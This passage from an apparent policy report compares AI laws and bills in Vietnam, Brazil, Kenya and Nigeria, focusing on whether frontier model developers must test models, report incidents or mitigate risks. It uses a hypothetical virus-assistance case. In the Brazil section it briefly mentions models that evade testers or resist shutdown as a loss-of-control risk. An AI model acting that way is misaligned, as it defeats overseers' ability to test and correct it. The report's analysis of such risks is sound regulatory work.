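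The entry that comes closest to covering a frontier model is the first one on education. It covers systems that give learners automated content for self-study under the curriculum, draw on uncontrolled data sources and have so many users that they could cause "systemic risks or widespread impacts on learners". It could apply to a frontier developer that launched a tutoring mode for Vietnamese schools. The developer would then have to assess its own conformity or hire an outside body to do so. That assessment would concern what pupils learn, so it need not cover dangerous capabilities.

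The general chatbot is most likely medium-risk, since people may mistake its text or images for human work. Under Article 10, the company classifies the chatbot itself, keeps a file supporting the classification, and notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology of the classification through an online portal before putting the chatbot into service. The ministry does not have to approve the chatbot, but it can later check it through reports, spot checks or independent assessments. If the company has classified the chatbot dishonestly, the authorities can order a new classification or suspend the chatbot's use.

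### Labels and the grace period

Article 11 requires the company to design the chatbot so that users know they are interacting with AI, and to put machine-readable marks on the audio, images and video it generates. Text doesn't need this mark, but a deployer that publishes AI-generated text must tell the public if the text could mislead them about real events or people.

Many existing services do not have to comply yet. Article 35 gives providers and deployers of systems that were operating before 1 March 2026 until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Until then, the authorities can suspend a system they think could cause serious harm. The article does not address what happens when a company puts a new model into an old chatbot, which frontier developers do several times a year. If the chatbot still counts as the same system, a model released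 in late 2026 would benefit from a grace period meant for systems already operating before March.

### Serious incidents

Article 12 contains the law's most important duty for a frontier developer, because it names developers and applies at every risk level. When a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must urgently fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also demand a suspension, a recall or a new assessment.

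The definition of a serious incident is broad, covering any event in a system's operation that causes or is likely to cause significant damage to life, health, property, cybersecurity, public order or the environment, among other things. An event can qualify even if the system did not malfunction and nobody has been hurt yet. Decree 142 details the procedure, and the final version gives companies more time to report than the draft did, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026).

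Suppose the company's tests in California show that its new model gives a layperson competent help with making a virus more dangerous, and the company releases the model anyway. Its notification to the ministry classifies the chatbot by the risk that users will mistake AI for a human, so the notification need not include the test result. The labels don't concern the result either. Article 12 probably does not yet apply, because the finding came from a laboratory abroad, not from operating a system in Vietnam.

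Once the chatbot is available, a user in Hanoi might obtain that help. This would plausibly count as a serious incident, and the company would have to act and notify the authorities. But it would first have to notice the conversation among millions of others, and by then the user would have the instructions. Recalling the chatbot would stop the next user, but if the company had released the model's weights, it could not recall the copies.

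Article 12 also gives developers a general responsibility to ensure safety and promptly detect incidents that could cause harm. The law does not specify any test, passing standard or duty to share results, though a strict regulator might argue that developers cannot meet this responsibility without first testing a frontier model. The prohibitions in Article 7 add few requirements for a frontier model's developer, since they mainly apply to people who misuse AI or who develop and provide it for a forbidden purpose, which a general chatbot does not have. Article 7 does prohibit training on data collected in breach of privacy, intellectual property or cybersecurity law, but this does not restrict what the model can do.

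### A frontier model inside a high-risk system

The stricter duties in Articles 13 and 14 apply if a customer puts the model to a listed use. If a Vietnamese bank builds a system on the company's model to score borrowers and approve loans above the central bank's threshold, with no loan officer involved, the bank is the provider of a high-risk system. It must manage the system's risks, check its data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow human intervention and complete a conformity assessment before using it. Only six of the 46 listed uses need certification by an outside body, and this is not one of them, so the bank can do the assessment itself.

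Article 15 of the decree requires the bank's risk management to suit the system's purpose, scope of deployment and level of risk (quoted in Nam Dương, *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*). The bank, like the maker of the hiring tool, therefore has no reason to test the model's knowledge of virology.

The California company has none of these duties. The law does not require it to give the bank the information the bank needs for its documentation, so the bank would have to negotiate for that in its contract. As a developer, the company does have the incident duty, and it may have to pay some of the cost of any damage. Under Article 29, if a high-risk system causes damage despite correct operation, the deployer compensates the victim and can then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer, subject to any agreement between them. A large model developer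 can probably write that agreement in its own favour.

A foreign provider of a high-risk system must also have a legal contact point in Vietnam, and a commercial presence or authorised representative there if the system needs outside certification. These requirements don't apply to a foreign provider of a medium-risk chatbot, so if the chatbot causes an incident, Vietnamese officials may have to pursue a company with no office, staff or representative in the country. The draft decree had a local-operations requirement, but the final version left it out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

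### What inspectors can ask for

The ministry can ask the company to explain its chatbot during an inspection or when there are signs of risk. Under Article 15, the company must then describe the chatbot's purpose, how it works at a functional level, its main input data and its safety measures. It does not have to reveal source code, detailed algorithms, parameters or trade secrets. Article 14 sets the same limit on disclosure for high-risk systems.

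Two later articles make the limit less clear. Article 28 requires organisations under inspection to hand over technical files, system logs, training data and other information needed to establish the cause of a violation or incident. Article 31 requires officials to keep such material confidential, and lists source code and algorithms among the things they might receive. The law does not settle how these provisions fit together, but one reading is that a company can refuse to reveal its code in routine explanations but may have to disclose more in an investigation.

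Evaluators can learn a good deal about a model's dangerous capabilities by questioning it through its ordinary interface, so the protection of its parameters may matter less than it appears to. The greater difficulty is that the company has no duty to run such evaluations or report what it found, so inspectors may have no results to request.

### General-purpose models as a national project

The law mentions general-purpose models only as something for Vietnam to build. Article 16 commits the state to providing AI infrastructure as a public service, including computing capacity, foundation models, general-purpose models, and language models for Vietnamese and ethnic minority languages. Article 18 gives priority to research on the same kinds of models, to support technological autonomy and national sovereignty. Neither article defines a general-purpose model or places a safety duty on its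 developer.

Article 16 could still affect foreign developers because it requires important applications in essential sectors, which the Prime Minister is to list, to run on national AI infrastructure. A frontier developer that wants its model used in those applications might have to let it run on computers the developer does not control. The rule's stated aims are safety, security and control, but it does not require anyone to test the model.

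### The duties in the October drafts

Two drafts from October 2025 treated frontier models very differently. The first, dated 6 October, was the *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), or "Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence", from Vietnam's National Assembly. It defined general-purpose models much as the EU Act does. Providers would have had to document training and testing, have a policy on intellectual property and inform the companies that built on their models.

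Models with "systemic risk" would have faced stricter rules. The draft adopted most of the EU's definition of that risk but replaced effects on the EU market with effects on Vietnam's economy, society and environment. A model would have qualified if it exceeded a compute threshold, if it had a large actual impact in Vietnam, or if a national AI committee designated it. The draft did not specify the threshold, which the Government was to set within six months of the law taking effect.

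A second version, also titled *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), followed on 10 October. It replaced the compute-only threshold with one that could also be based on a model's scale or range of applications. It required every provider of a general-purpose model to assess its risks and publish basic information about them, with an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. It also let the authorities suspend a systemic-risk model while reassessing it, or ban it from the Vietnamese market.

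| | Draft of 6 October | Draft of 10 October | Law in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a general-purpose model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Threshold for stricter duties | Training compute; Government to set the figure | Scale, computing capacity or range of applications; Government to set the figure | None |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | For systemic-risk models | For systemic-risk models | None |
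| Notice before release | For models above the threshold | For models above the threshold or with high-impact capabilities | Risk level of medium- and high-risk systems |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | Yes | None |
| Power to ban a model | None in the model articles | Yes | None specific to models |

Both drafts of Vietnam's law gave the top class of models the same four duties as Article 55 of the EU Act: evaluation with adversarial testing, mitigation of systemic risks, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Draft AI Law for Consultation Released* (2025) described the rules as modelled on EU concepts. So Vietnam's drafters adapted the EU's final scheme, not just the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no chapter on models.

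Under the draft of 10 October, the company in the virus example would probably have had to notify the authorities before release and test its model adversarially. It would also have had to reduce the risk the tests revealed. Much would have depended on the threshold, how the ministry checked the tests and whether it was willing to ban a popular product.

The drafts also had a weakness on open-weight models. They exempted open-source models from some duties but withdrew the exemption for models with systemic risk. But the stricter duties applied to providers, and the drafts' definition of a provider excluded anyone who released a model as open source for non-commercial purposes. A frontier developer that did this might have argued that it had none of these duties.

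### How the duties disappeared

The model duties disappeared in the last weeks before the vote. The Assembly debated the bill in plenary on 21 November 2025, and a new draft came out within days. *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* (Dinh, 2025) reported on 25 November that this draft reduced the obligations for general-purpose models and removed data-localisation and registration requirements for foreign providers. The draft still had four risk tiers. The law that passed two weeks later had three tiers, put the prohibited practices in a separate article, and contained no model duties.

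It is unclear why the Assembly dropped them. The closest thing to an official rationale is in VJST's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes the bill in general terms as a "framework law", flexible enough to keep up with the technology and meant to balance control with the promotion of AI. That could explain leaving a compute threshold to a decree, but the October drafts had already done this and still kept the duties. The cuts came together with other relief for foreign firms, which suggests another motive but does not prove one. Nam Anh's *The draft Artificial Intelligence Law is to be adjusted* (2025) reports that deputies' requests in the final days included changes to the AI fund, the national AI committee and the protection of vulnerable groups.

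Vietnam's earlier Law on Digital Technology Industry, also from 2025, had a chapter on AI, but Article 33 of the new AI law repealed it. Any requirements that chapter would have placed on model developers no longer apply.

Decree 142 exempted models from classification, though the Assembly may have expected the Government to restore the model duties by decree. The Prime Minister sets the high-risk list under Article 13 and could still add general-purpose chatbots to it without a vote in the Assembly. A frontier developer would then need a risk-management system, a conformity assessment and a legal contact point in Vietnam for its chatbot. A developer that only supplied its model to other companies would still have little more than the incident duty.

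## Which developing countries have tried to regulate model developers?

Brazil has come closest to regulating model developers. In December 2024 its Senate passed an AI bill with a separate section on general-purpose and generative AI, and the bill has been in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, ever since. The section would make developers document the risks of certain general-purpose systems before release, but it would not clearly oblige them to run any particular test or to reduce the risks they find. Kenya and Nigeria also have bills that would bind AI providers, but their duties tend to depend on the context in which somebody uses a system.

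### Brazil's original text

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of Brazil's Senate, introduced Bill 2338 in May 2023, a month before the European Parliament voted for duties on providers of foundation models. Article 13 required providers to assess the level of risk of every AI system before putting it on the market, according to AGORA's English version, *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023). One sentence added that providers of general-purpose systems had to include the intended purposes or applications in the assessment. Article 17 listed fourteen high-risk purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical diagnosis.

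A developer might have described a general chatbot's purpose as answering questions, drafting letters and writing code. None of these is on the list, so the chatbot would probably not have been classed as high-risk. The developer would not have listed competent help with making a virus more dangerous, because no developer intends its chatbot for that. The text's principles did include mitigating "systemic risks", even those from unintentional uses, but the text did not define the term.

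### Who the Senate's text covers

The Senate approved a much longer version on 10 December 2024, after senators had proposed almost 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). In a machine translation published by the law firm Campos Thomaz, Article 4 defines a general-purpose AI system as one built on a model trained on large-scale data. The system must be able to perform a wide variety of tasks, including some it wasn't trained for, and other companies must be able to integrate it into different systems or applications. This is close to the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, except that the Brazilian text defines a system.

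The difference matters less than it might, because Article 30 applies whether a developer provides its system "as a stand-alone model" or inside another product. A company that trains a frontier model and sells access to it would therefore have duties even if it offered no chatbot. The bill's definition of a developer otherwise resembles the EU's definition of a provider. It covers anyone who develops an AI system, or commissions one, to put it on the market or use it in a service under their own name, for a fee or for free.

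The bill defines generative AI separately, as a model designed to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or code. Most of the section applies to developers of "general-purpose and generative" systems, which could mean systems of either kind or only those that are both. A committee record from the Senado Federal suggests that either kind is enough, since the committee accepted an amendment by Senator Alessandro Vieira to add generative systems to duties first written for general-purpose ones. But the definition of systemic risk, which Batista (2025) quotes in Portuguese in *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023*, refers to a single system that is both. A frontier language model is covered on either reading, but a small image generator may be covered only if being generative is enough.

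### Assessing systemic risk without a threshold

Article 29 requires the developers of these systems to document how they developed them and to carry out a preliminary assessment of their expected levels of risk, including potential systemic risk. The 2023 text required everyone to do a preliminary assessment, but the Senate made it voluntary for other systems. Under Article 12, a company "may" do one, and this is treated as good practice. The maker of a tool that ranks job applicants could therefore skip the preliminary assessment, unlike the maker of a general chatbot, but it would still have to do a fuller impact assessment because recruitment is a high-risk use.

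The result determines whether the stricter duties in Article 30 apply. The bill defines systemic risk as potential negative effects of a general-purpose and generative system "with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". It has no compute threshold and no equivalent of the EU's "high-impact capabilities".

With this approach, Brazil would not have to keep updating a number, and the definition could cover a model that became dangerous with little compute. But each developer would judge its own model without a fixed point of comparison, and would have an obvious interest in finding no systemic risk. The authorities could reclassify a system after hearing the developer's defence, and could order an impact assessment, but they would first need a reason to doubt the developer's conclusion. The bill requires developers of high-risk systems to share their preliminary assessments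 with the authorities, but for other systems it only lets a regulator ask for them.

### The seven requirements of Article 30

Before a developer makes a system with systemic risk available or markets it for commercial purposes, it would have to:

- describe the general-purpose model;
- document the tests and analyses it has carried out to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, "as appropriate and technically feasible";
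- document the risks that remain after development because it could not mitigate them;
- use only datasets that comply with the law on collection and processing, especially for personal data, and that have adequate governance;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- apply standards that reduce the system's use of energy and other resources, and its waste;
- write technical documentation and instructions that developers, distributors and users can understand.

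The requirement for documentation and instructions also came from amendments by Vieira, which the committee accepted in part.

Most of this list resembles the EU's basic duties for all general-purpose models, in Article 53, more than the stricter ones in Article 55. Brazil would ask for much the same as Article 53, but only from developers whose systems pose systemic risk. Of the four duties that the EU reserves for its own systemic-risk class, the Senate's text has only partial equivalents:

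| EU duty under Article 55 | Closest provision in the Senate's text | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Document tests and analyses (Article 30) | No required test or method |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Preliminary assessment (Article 29); document remaining risks (Article 30) | No express duty to mitigate |
| Track and report serious incidents | Report serious incidents (Article 42) | Applies to all AI companies, but only after regulators set criteria and deadlines |
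| Protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack | General duty to ensure that systems are secure (Article 17) | No specific duty to protect the model or its hardware |

The incident duty is the closest match. Article 42 covers, among other things, risks to life, interruptions of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights. A regulator could then order the company to reverse or limit the effects.

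A separate provision, in the part on impact assessments, could matter more for catastrophic risk. A company that learns of an unexpected and relevant risk to people's rights after releasing a system would have to tell the regulator and other companies in the chain immediately, even if nobody had been hurt. Schwab and colleagues found that the jurisdictions they studied generally lacked duties to report near misses, and this provision comes close to creating such a duty. Batista, a professor, proposed going further in a July 2025 submission to the Chamber. The submission would define an "adverse event" as any failure or unexpected behaviour that reveals a risk, even if no harm follows, and would require developers of high-risk systems to monitor incidents and adverse effects continuously.

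### The mitigation duty that the Senate deleted

The Senate's text omits Article 31, an article in the previous version that would have been the nearest equivalent to the EU's duty to mitigate. Brasil de Fato reported that, before putting a system on the market, a developer would have had to adopt measures to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information, freedom of expression and access to information.

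On 5 December 2024, five days before the full Senate voted, the rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, removed the article to get the bill through committee. The opposition had asked for provisions on the integrity of information to be removed because it feared that a duty to combat disinformation would restrict free speech. The government's leader in Congress, Randolfe Rodrigues, called the deleted text somewhat confusing and said its removal did not harm the principle. In the report, neither side discusses how the deletion would affect model safety.

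André Fernandes, who directs a law and technology institute in Recife, said the changes weakened the bill but might make little difference, since the integrity of information remained among its founding principles. A similar argument could be made about mitigation, because Article 3 still lists the "prevention, precaution and mitigation of risks and damages" as a principle. A regulator can cite a principle, but it is much weaker than a duty that a developer must meet before release.

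The bill does keep one narrower duty of prevention. Developers must take measures to stop people using their systems in ways that Article 13 bans. These include producing images of child sexual abuse, operating autonomous weapons, and inducing people to behave in ways that harm themselves or others. The ban probably would not cover someone who already wants to make a pathogen and asks a chatbot for help, because the chatbot would not have induced them to do anything.

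The Senate's text would require the California company in the earlier virus example to record its test results and any remaining risk before selling access in Brazil. It could then release the model. The EU Act would require it to mitigate the risk, as Vietnam's October drafts would have.

Brazilian inspectors could at least ask for the file, while Vietnamese inspectors may have nothing similar to request. If the file showed that the company knew of the danger, it could also help victims in court. Article 37 would have the judge reverse the burden of proof if a victim was at a disadvantage or if the way the system worked made proof excessively difficult. The company would then have to explain why it released the model despite the danger.

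### Would the duties cover biological weapons or loss of control?

The section on general-purpose AI does not mention biological weapons or loss of control over AI, so whether it covers these risks depends on how a regulator reads its general terms.

There is a good case that the bill's definition of systemic risk covers biological weapons. Brazil's constitution protects the right to life, and a model that helped someone start an epidemic would have a significant impact on that right. The definition includes "potential" effects, so it can apply before anyone is harmed. Article 29 also tells developers to apply the criteria that regulators would use to add new uses to the bill's high-risk list. These include whether damage can be reversed, the risk to collective human health, and a high potential for systemic damage, "such as to cybersecurity". A developer that applied them honestly would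 find it hard to leave out pathogens or large cyberattacks.

A developer could also argue for a narrower reading. Article 29 directs the assessment towards the "reasonably expected purposes of use", and making a weapon is not among them. Article 30 refers to tests the developer has carried out, so a developer that never tested its model's knowledge of virology might say it had nothing to document. The regulator could answer that a developer cannot identify foreseeable risks without looking for them, and that the EU Act's recitals already list help with biological weapons as a risk of these models. The regulator would have the stronger argument, but the developer would already have released the model.

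Loss of control is harder to fit into the text. The definition requires an impact on fundamental rights, and a model that evades its testers or resists being switched off may not yet have affected anyone's rights. Some of the best evidence, such as the UK AI Security Institute's account of agents acting against real systems and people, also comes from tests before release. Article 1 exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests "under real conditions". It is unclear whether that exception would include a test that was meant to be contained but reached the outside world by mistake.

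The National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) would probably regulate general chatbots. The Senate's text makes it the coordinator of a new system of AI regulators and gives it full powers wherever no sector regulator exists. The ANPD has worked mainly on personal data, so judging a claim about a model's ability to assist with virology would be new to it, though a committee of experts and scientists would help.

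### Open models, downstream firms and waivers

The bill's two provisions on open-weight models do not fit together well. Article 30 applies even to systems released under a free and open-source licence. Article 1 directs regulators to create simplified regimes, with more flexible obligations, for "open and free standards and formats" unless they are high-risk. High risk and systemic risk are different categories in the bill, so an open-weight model with systemic risk but no listed high-risk use could fall under Article 30 and also qualify for lighter treatment. The EU Act avoids this problem by excluding models with systemic risk from its open-source exemption.

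Article 30 also contains the phrase "for commercial purposes". If it qualifies the whole sentence, a company that published its model's weights for researchers might be exempt from the requirements. Vietnam's October drafts had a similar gap for non-commercial releases. A company that gives weights away to attract paying customers to its other services would have a weaker claim to be non-commercial, and the definition of a developer includes those who charge nothing.

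Article 32 requires a developer that offers its system for third parties to build on, for instance through a programming interface, to cooperate with them so that they can mitigate risks and respect people's rights. A Brazilian software company that built a hiring tool on a frontier model could invoke this duty to get information for its impact assessment. The duty would last as long as the developer provides and supports the service, so a developer that publishes its model's weights and offers no continuing service may owe its users little or nothing under this article. Vietnam's law has no such duty.

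The Brazilian software company might itself become a developer, because the bill treats a distributor or deployer as one if it substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose. Unlike the EU's test, Brazil's sets no numerical threshold, and turning a general-purpose model into a hiring tool plausibly changes its purpose. The company would then have a developer's duties for a high-risk system, but probably not those in Article 30, because a tool that only ranks applicants is no longer general-purpose.

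All of these duties could also shrink after enactment. Article 33 lets the ANPD, working with the other regulators, decide when to simplify or waive the section's obligations, based on the risk involved and the state of the technology. The ANPD could reasonably use this power to spare the maker of a small image generator from paperwork, but it could also excuse a frontier developer, and the text sets no minimum that must remain. The EU Act gives the Commission no comparable power to waive the duties for a model in its systemic-risk class.

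In Brazil, developers could write codes of good practice to show that they comply, and the ANPD would approve codes of conduct and self-regulation for general-purpose AI. The EU also relies on a code of practice, but that code details how developers can meet the AI Act's duties to evaluate models and mitigate risks. A Brazilian code would include adversarial testing only if its signatories or the regulator chose to add it.

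### The bill in the Chamber

The bill had become milder before it reached the Chamber. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* describes a 28 November 2024 version in which the rapporteur, partly in response to industry, moved away from stricter obligations for high-risk activities. The Chamber then set up a special committee, which was still holding hearings in September 2025.

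In December 2025 the government added a second bill, No. 6237/2025, because a bill that began in the Senate could not safely set up the regulatory system on its own. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* explains that, under the constitution, only the executive can propose laws that create administrative structures. The government's bill would confirm the ANPD's role and let it issue binding rules on incident reporting and impact assessments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the national system for the development, regulation and governance*. Congress needs to combine the two bills. Without rules from a regulator, the incident-reporting duty in Article 42 would not take effect, and nobody could approve a code for general-purpose AI.

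The Chamber also has other bills to choose from. Demarest's *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives* (2026) reports that deputies filed two more AI bills in February 2026, at least one of which includes specific requirements for high-impact systems.

Congress has repeatedly delayed the vote on Bill 2338. On 9 June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* reported that Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the rapporteur in the Chamber, was still drafting his report. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. By mid-July, Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo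 legal*, 2026).

Bill 2338 was still in the Chamber on 5 November, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026). On 3 December the Chamber passed a separate technology bill on competition in digital markets (Brasil de Fato's *Câmara aprova projeto para regular concorrência em mercados digitais*, 2026). There was no sign by then of a vote on Bill 2338 or of a published text from Ribeiro, so it is unknown whether the bill's section on general-purpose AI will survive.

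A vote in the Chamber might not settle the matter either, because the bill goes back to the Senate if the deputies make significant changes. Motta therefore has good reason to want an agreement in advance, but the two houses may then negotiate the section on general-purpose AI before anyone outside Congress sees the result. The last such negotiation, in December 2024, removed Article 31.

### Kenya and Nigeria

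Neither Kenya's bill nor Nigeria's had passed by 30 July 2026. Schwab and colleagues count both countries' drafts among the most demanding on AI providers in their sample. They cite these drafts as a reason for choosing countries by their position in the AI economy instead of by wealth, since a sample of rich countries would have missed them.

The sample contains so little binding law that a draft can stand out without being very strict. Both bills would require providers to assess risks and evaluate their systems, but the researchers coded only Kenya's as also requiring them to report serious incidents.

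Because the evaluation duties tend to depend on context, they may largely miss frontier developers. A Kenyan lender that used a frontier model to score borrowers would be a natural target. The developer in California would be covered only if the bill's definition of "provider" included companies that supply models for other people's systems, or if the developer offered its own system in a context that the bill covers. A general chatbot might not count as such a system.

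Kenya's and Nigeria's definitions do little to close the gap in coverage of frontier models. Kenya's is in a policy document, not a law, and Nigeria's term, "generative AI", does not distinguish models that could help with a cyberattack or a pathogen from those that could not. Brazil tries to make that distinction with its category of systemic risk, though it leaves developers to make the first judgement about whether their models belong in it.

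The missing reporting duty could be a bigger problem for a Nigerian regulator than the definition. An evaluation before release will miss some dangers, and a regulator that receives no reports afterwards has no good way to find out which ones. Vietnam does the opposite, requiring incident reports but no evaluation of the model. Kenya's bill would require both, which makes it the more complete of the two African drafts on paper. Its value against catastrophic risk would still depend on whether the evaluation covered the model itself or only the lender's scoring system.

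### How far the bills change the pattern

Brazil's bill is an exception to the general pattern. The Senate's text defines general-purpose AI, includes a separate section for its developers and adds requirements for systemic risk. Kenya's and Nigeria's bills are stricter than most on providers, but, as is usual, they mostly tie duties to how AI is used.

Drafts are a poor guide to what countries will enact, though. Vietnam's National Assembly dropped the duties on model developers from its bill in the last weeks before the vote, and Brazil's Senate deleted the mitigation duty from its bill in the last week. Both changes weakened the rules for frontier developers, but two cases do not prove that legislatures usually remove such duties late.

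Legislators in Brazil and Vietnam knew about the EU's later rules for models and adapted them, so the gap can't be explained by governments copying the EU's early proposal without learning of those rules. If the Chamber passes the Senate's section unchanged, Brazil will be the first developing country with a law that includes duties written specifically for developers of general-purpose AI. Those developers will have to keep a record of dangers that the law does not expressly require them to reduce.

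## Why do most of these laws leave model developers out?

No single reason explains every country. Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru all finished their rules after the EU had published its model rules, so the common explanation that drafters copied an earlier EU text fits few of the laws. Brazil and Vietnam are the clearest cases of legislators weakening duties on developers. In Brazil, companies had lobbied for lighter rules, and in Vietnam the cuts came with other relief for foreign firms. News reports from both countries contain little about whether anyone discussed the safety of models.

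Most evidence on motives is indirect and comes from changes between drafts, press investigations and comparisons between countries. Explanatory notes and replies to consultations would be better evidence. Schwab and colleagues leave drafting history to later research and offer their explanations only as hypotheses.

### An outdated template

If timing were the reason, laws drafted before the EU settled its rules for models would lack duties for model developers, and later laws would include them. Almada and Radu (2024) point out in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the EU's 2021 proposal, which sorted systems by intended use, was a poor fit for models with many uses.

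Brazil fits the prediction well. Its May 2023 bill had one sentence on general-purpose systems, while the Senate's December 2024 version had a whole section. Peru fits partly, because its 2025 regulation implements a law from July 2023, five months before EU negotiators agreed on duties for model developers.

Timing does not explain the later texts. Kazakhstan and Vietnam passed their laws in late 2025, and the Nigerian and Kenyan bills date from November 2025 and February 2026. All four came more than a year after the EU Act entered into force, yet they mostly regulate uses of AI. Vietnam is the clearest counterexample, because its drafters adapted the EU's final scheme and the National Assembly then dropped it.

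A weaker version of the explanation relies on the EU Act's structure rather than its date. The EU can legislate only within the powers its member states have given it, and Almada and Radu explain that protecting fundamental rights is not a sufficient legal basis on its own. The Commission therefore based the Act on the EU's power to regulate the single market and used the methods of product-safety law, which deals with finished products. Peru and Kenya had no such constraint, but a government that copies the Act's structure also adopts its focus on products. The EU added the rules for models later, so a government can leave them out without rewriting the rest.

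This may be why the tiers have spread further than the model duties, but it does not explain why a particular government left the duties out. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, expects regulators to copy selectively from one another, based partly on how similar they think their circumstances are. One difference is that developing countries have no frontier developers.

### No frontier developer at home

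As Schwab and colleagues put it, the government of a country with no frontier developer has to regulate companies that it can neither license nor tax. It might reasonably decide that imposing legal obligations on them would be pointless.

But the EU and South Korea also have no frontier developer by the study's test, and both impose duties on model developers. France's Mistral AI builds general-purpose models, but with too little compute to count as a frontier developer. Among the countries the study covers, stricter proposals appear to go with weaker AI industries. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding duties on providers, while Japan and Singapore, which have stronger AI industries, prefer voluntary tools. Schwab and colleagues leave open whether regulatory ambition really falls as industry grows. Drafting a bill also takes a government much less effort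 than enforcing a law, and none of the four countries' bills has passed.

Developing countries have enforced their laws against foreign technology companies before. Nigeria's competition and consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 for breaking local data-protection rules, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025). Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X until it paid $5 million in fines and removed several accounts, according to *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, a critique of EU-style rules from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank that technology companies help fund.

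Market size may matter more than where developers are based, since a company has more to lose by leaving a large market. This would help explain why the EU imposes duties on model developers. But India also has a large market and imposes none, and South Korea fits the explanation only if its consumers' wealth makes up for its smaller population.

The lack of domestic model developers seems to influence which companies get duties when a government extends older laws to AI. Of the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues recorded, 113 existed before they took on AI work, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. The older bodies mostly regulate the courts, banks, online platforms and distributors of campaign material that they already supervised.

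The central bank of the United Arab Emirates shows why this approach is attractive. Its 2026 guidance on AI is not formally binding, but an expert told the researchers that a licensed institution would risk losing its licence by ignoring it. The bank has no such power over a model developer in California. This explanation fits India, the Emirates and most of the AI rules already in force in Brazil. It fits Vietnam less well, because its new general law applies to foreign organisations and requires developers to deal with incidents.

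### Attracting and building models

Governments that want AI investment or models of their own have a reason to leave developers out of their AI laws. Vietnam fits this explanation best because its law commits the state to building general-purpose models but places no specific duties on their developers.

Brazil's government also wants the country to develop its own models. According to The Rio Times, it has allocated R$23 billion (about $4.1 billion) for 2024–2028 to computing infrastructure and Portuguese-language foundation models, and it offers tax incentives for data centres. In the debate over copyright, industry groups warned that if training in Brazil became expensive and legally uncertain, companies would train models abroad and sell the products in Brazil.

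That warning makes sense for rules on training inside the country. But a duty to evaluate any model sold in Brazil would apply wherever the developer trained it, so it would give nobody a reason to move a data centre, though it might give a developer a reason not to sell in Brazil.

A government could also use a compute threshold to exempt its national models. It could fund a model with 8 billion parameters, like the smaller imaginary one, and adopt the EU's threshold for systemic risk, which would cover only much larger foreign models. Industrial policy therefore explains the lack of duties on all general-purpose models better than it explains the lack of duties on frontier models.

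South Korea is both promoting its AI industry and regulating models. CEPA describes the country's AI Basic Act as part of a package with tax breaks and research funds for national AI champions, and the act still has rules for models above a compute threshold. Brazil's Senate passed its section on general-purpose AI while the government's investment plan was under way.

### Few specialists and little access

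Checking a developer's claim that its model cannot help with a biological weapon requires people who understand both AI evaluation and biology, and the developer may not give them enough access. The Tony Blair Institute says that regulators in the Global South often lack subject-matter experts and that skilled people leave for jobs abroad. Data protection has had large gaps in enforcement capacity too. ITIF reports that Kenya's data-protection authority had a 76% resource gap under the government's plan for 2022–2025, and that Egypt passed a law in 2020 but still had no authority to enforce it in 2022.

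State capacity does not explain well which countries place duties on model developers. Kenya and Nigeria have drafted demanding duties despite limited capacity, although they may not have thought much about enforcement. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study have an AI safety institute or a similar evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. The UK, Japan and Canada evaluate models themselves, with developers taking part by agreement. Schwab and colleagues conclude that these bodies lack a legal mandate more than technical skill.

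Use-based tiers also need a lot of supervision, and Peru adopted them even though analysts doubted it could enforce them. A regulator of frontier models would deal with a few developers and perhaps tens of models, while a regulator of high-risk uses may have to check thousands of employers, banks and clinics. But each of those checks takes less specialised knowledge, and the firms are within the regulator's reach.

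Weak capacity justifies avoiding duties that require the state to repeat a developer's tests, but it is a poor reason to leave out documentation or notification, which a small office could at least receive and file. Vietnam asks developers to report incidents, so its government evidently expects to handle some information from them.

### Lobbying and trade pressure

The best evidence of lobbying comes from Brazil. Nucleo, a Brazilian news outlet, found that the Senate's AI bill had moved towards self-regulation and lost safeguards against high-risk systems capable of generating child sexual abuse material. Several sources told its reporters that technology companies had pushed for the change, arguing that tighter controls would harm innovation in Brazil. The Senate committee had postponed its vote five times since May 2024 before deciding to revise the high-risk rules. The Pulitzer Center,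 which supports investigative journalism, also published a report that private-sector lobbying had led to several revisions.

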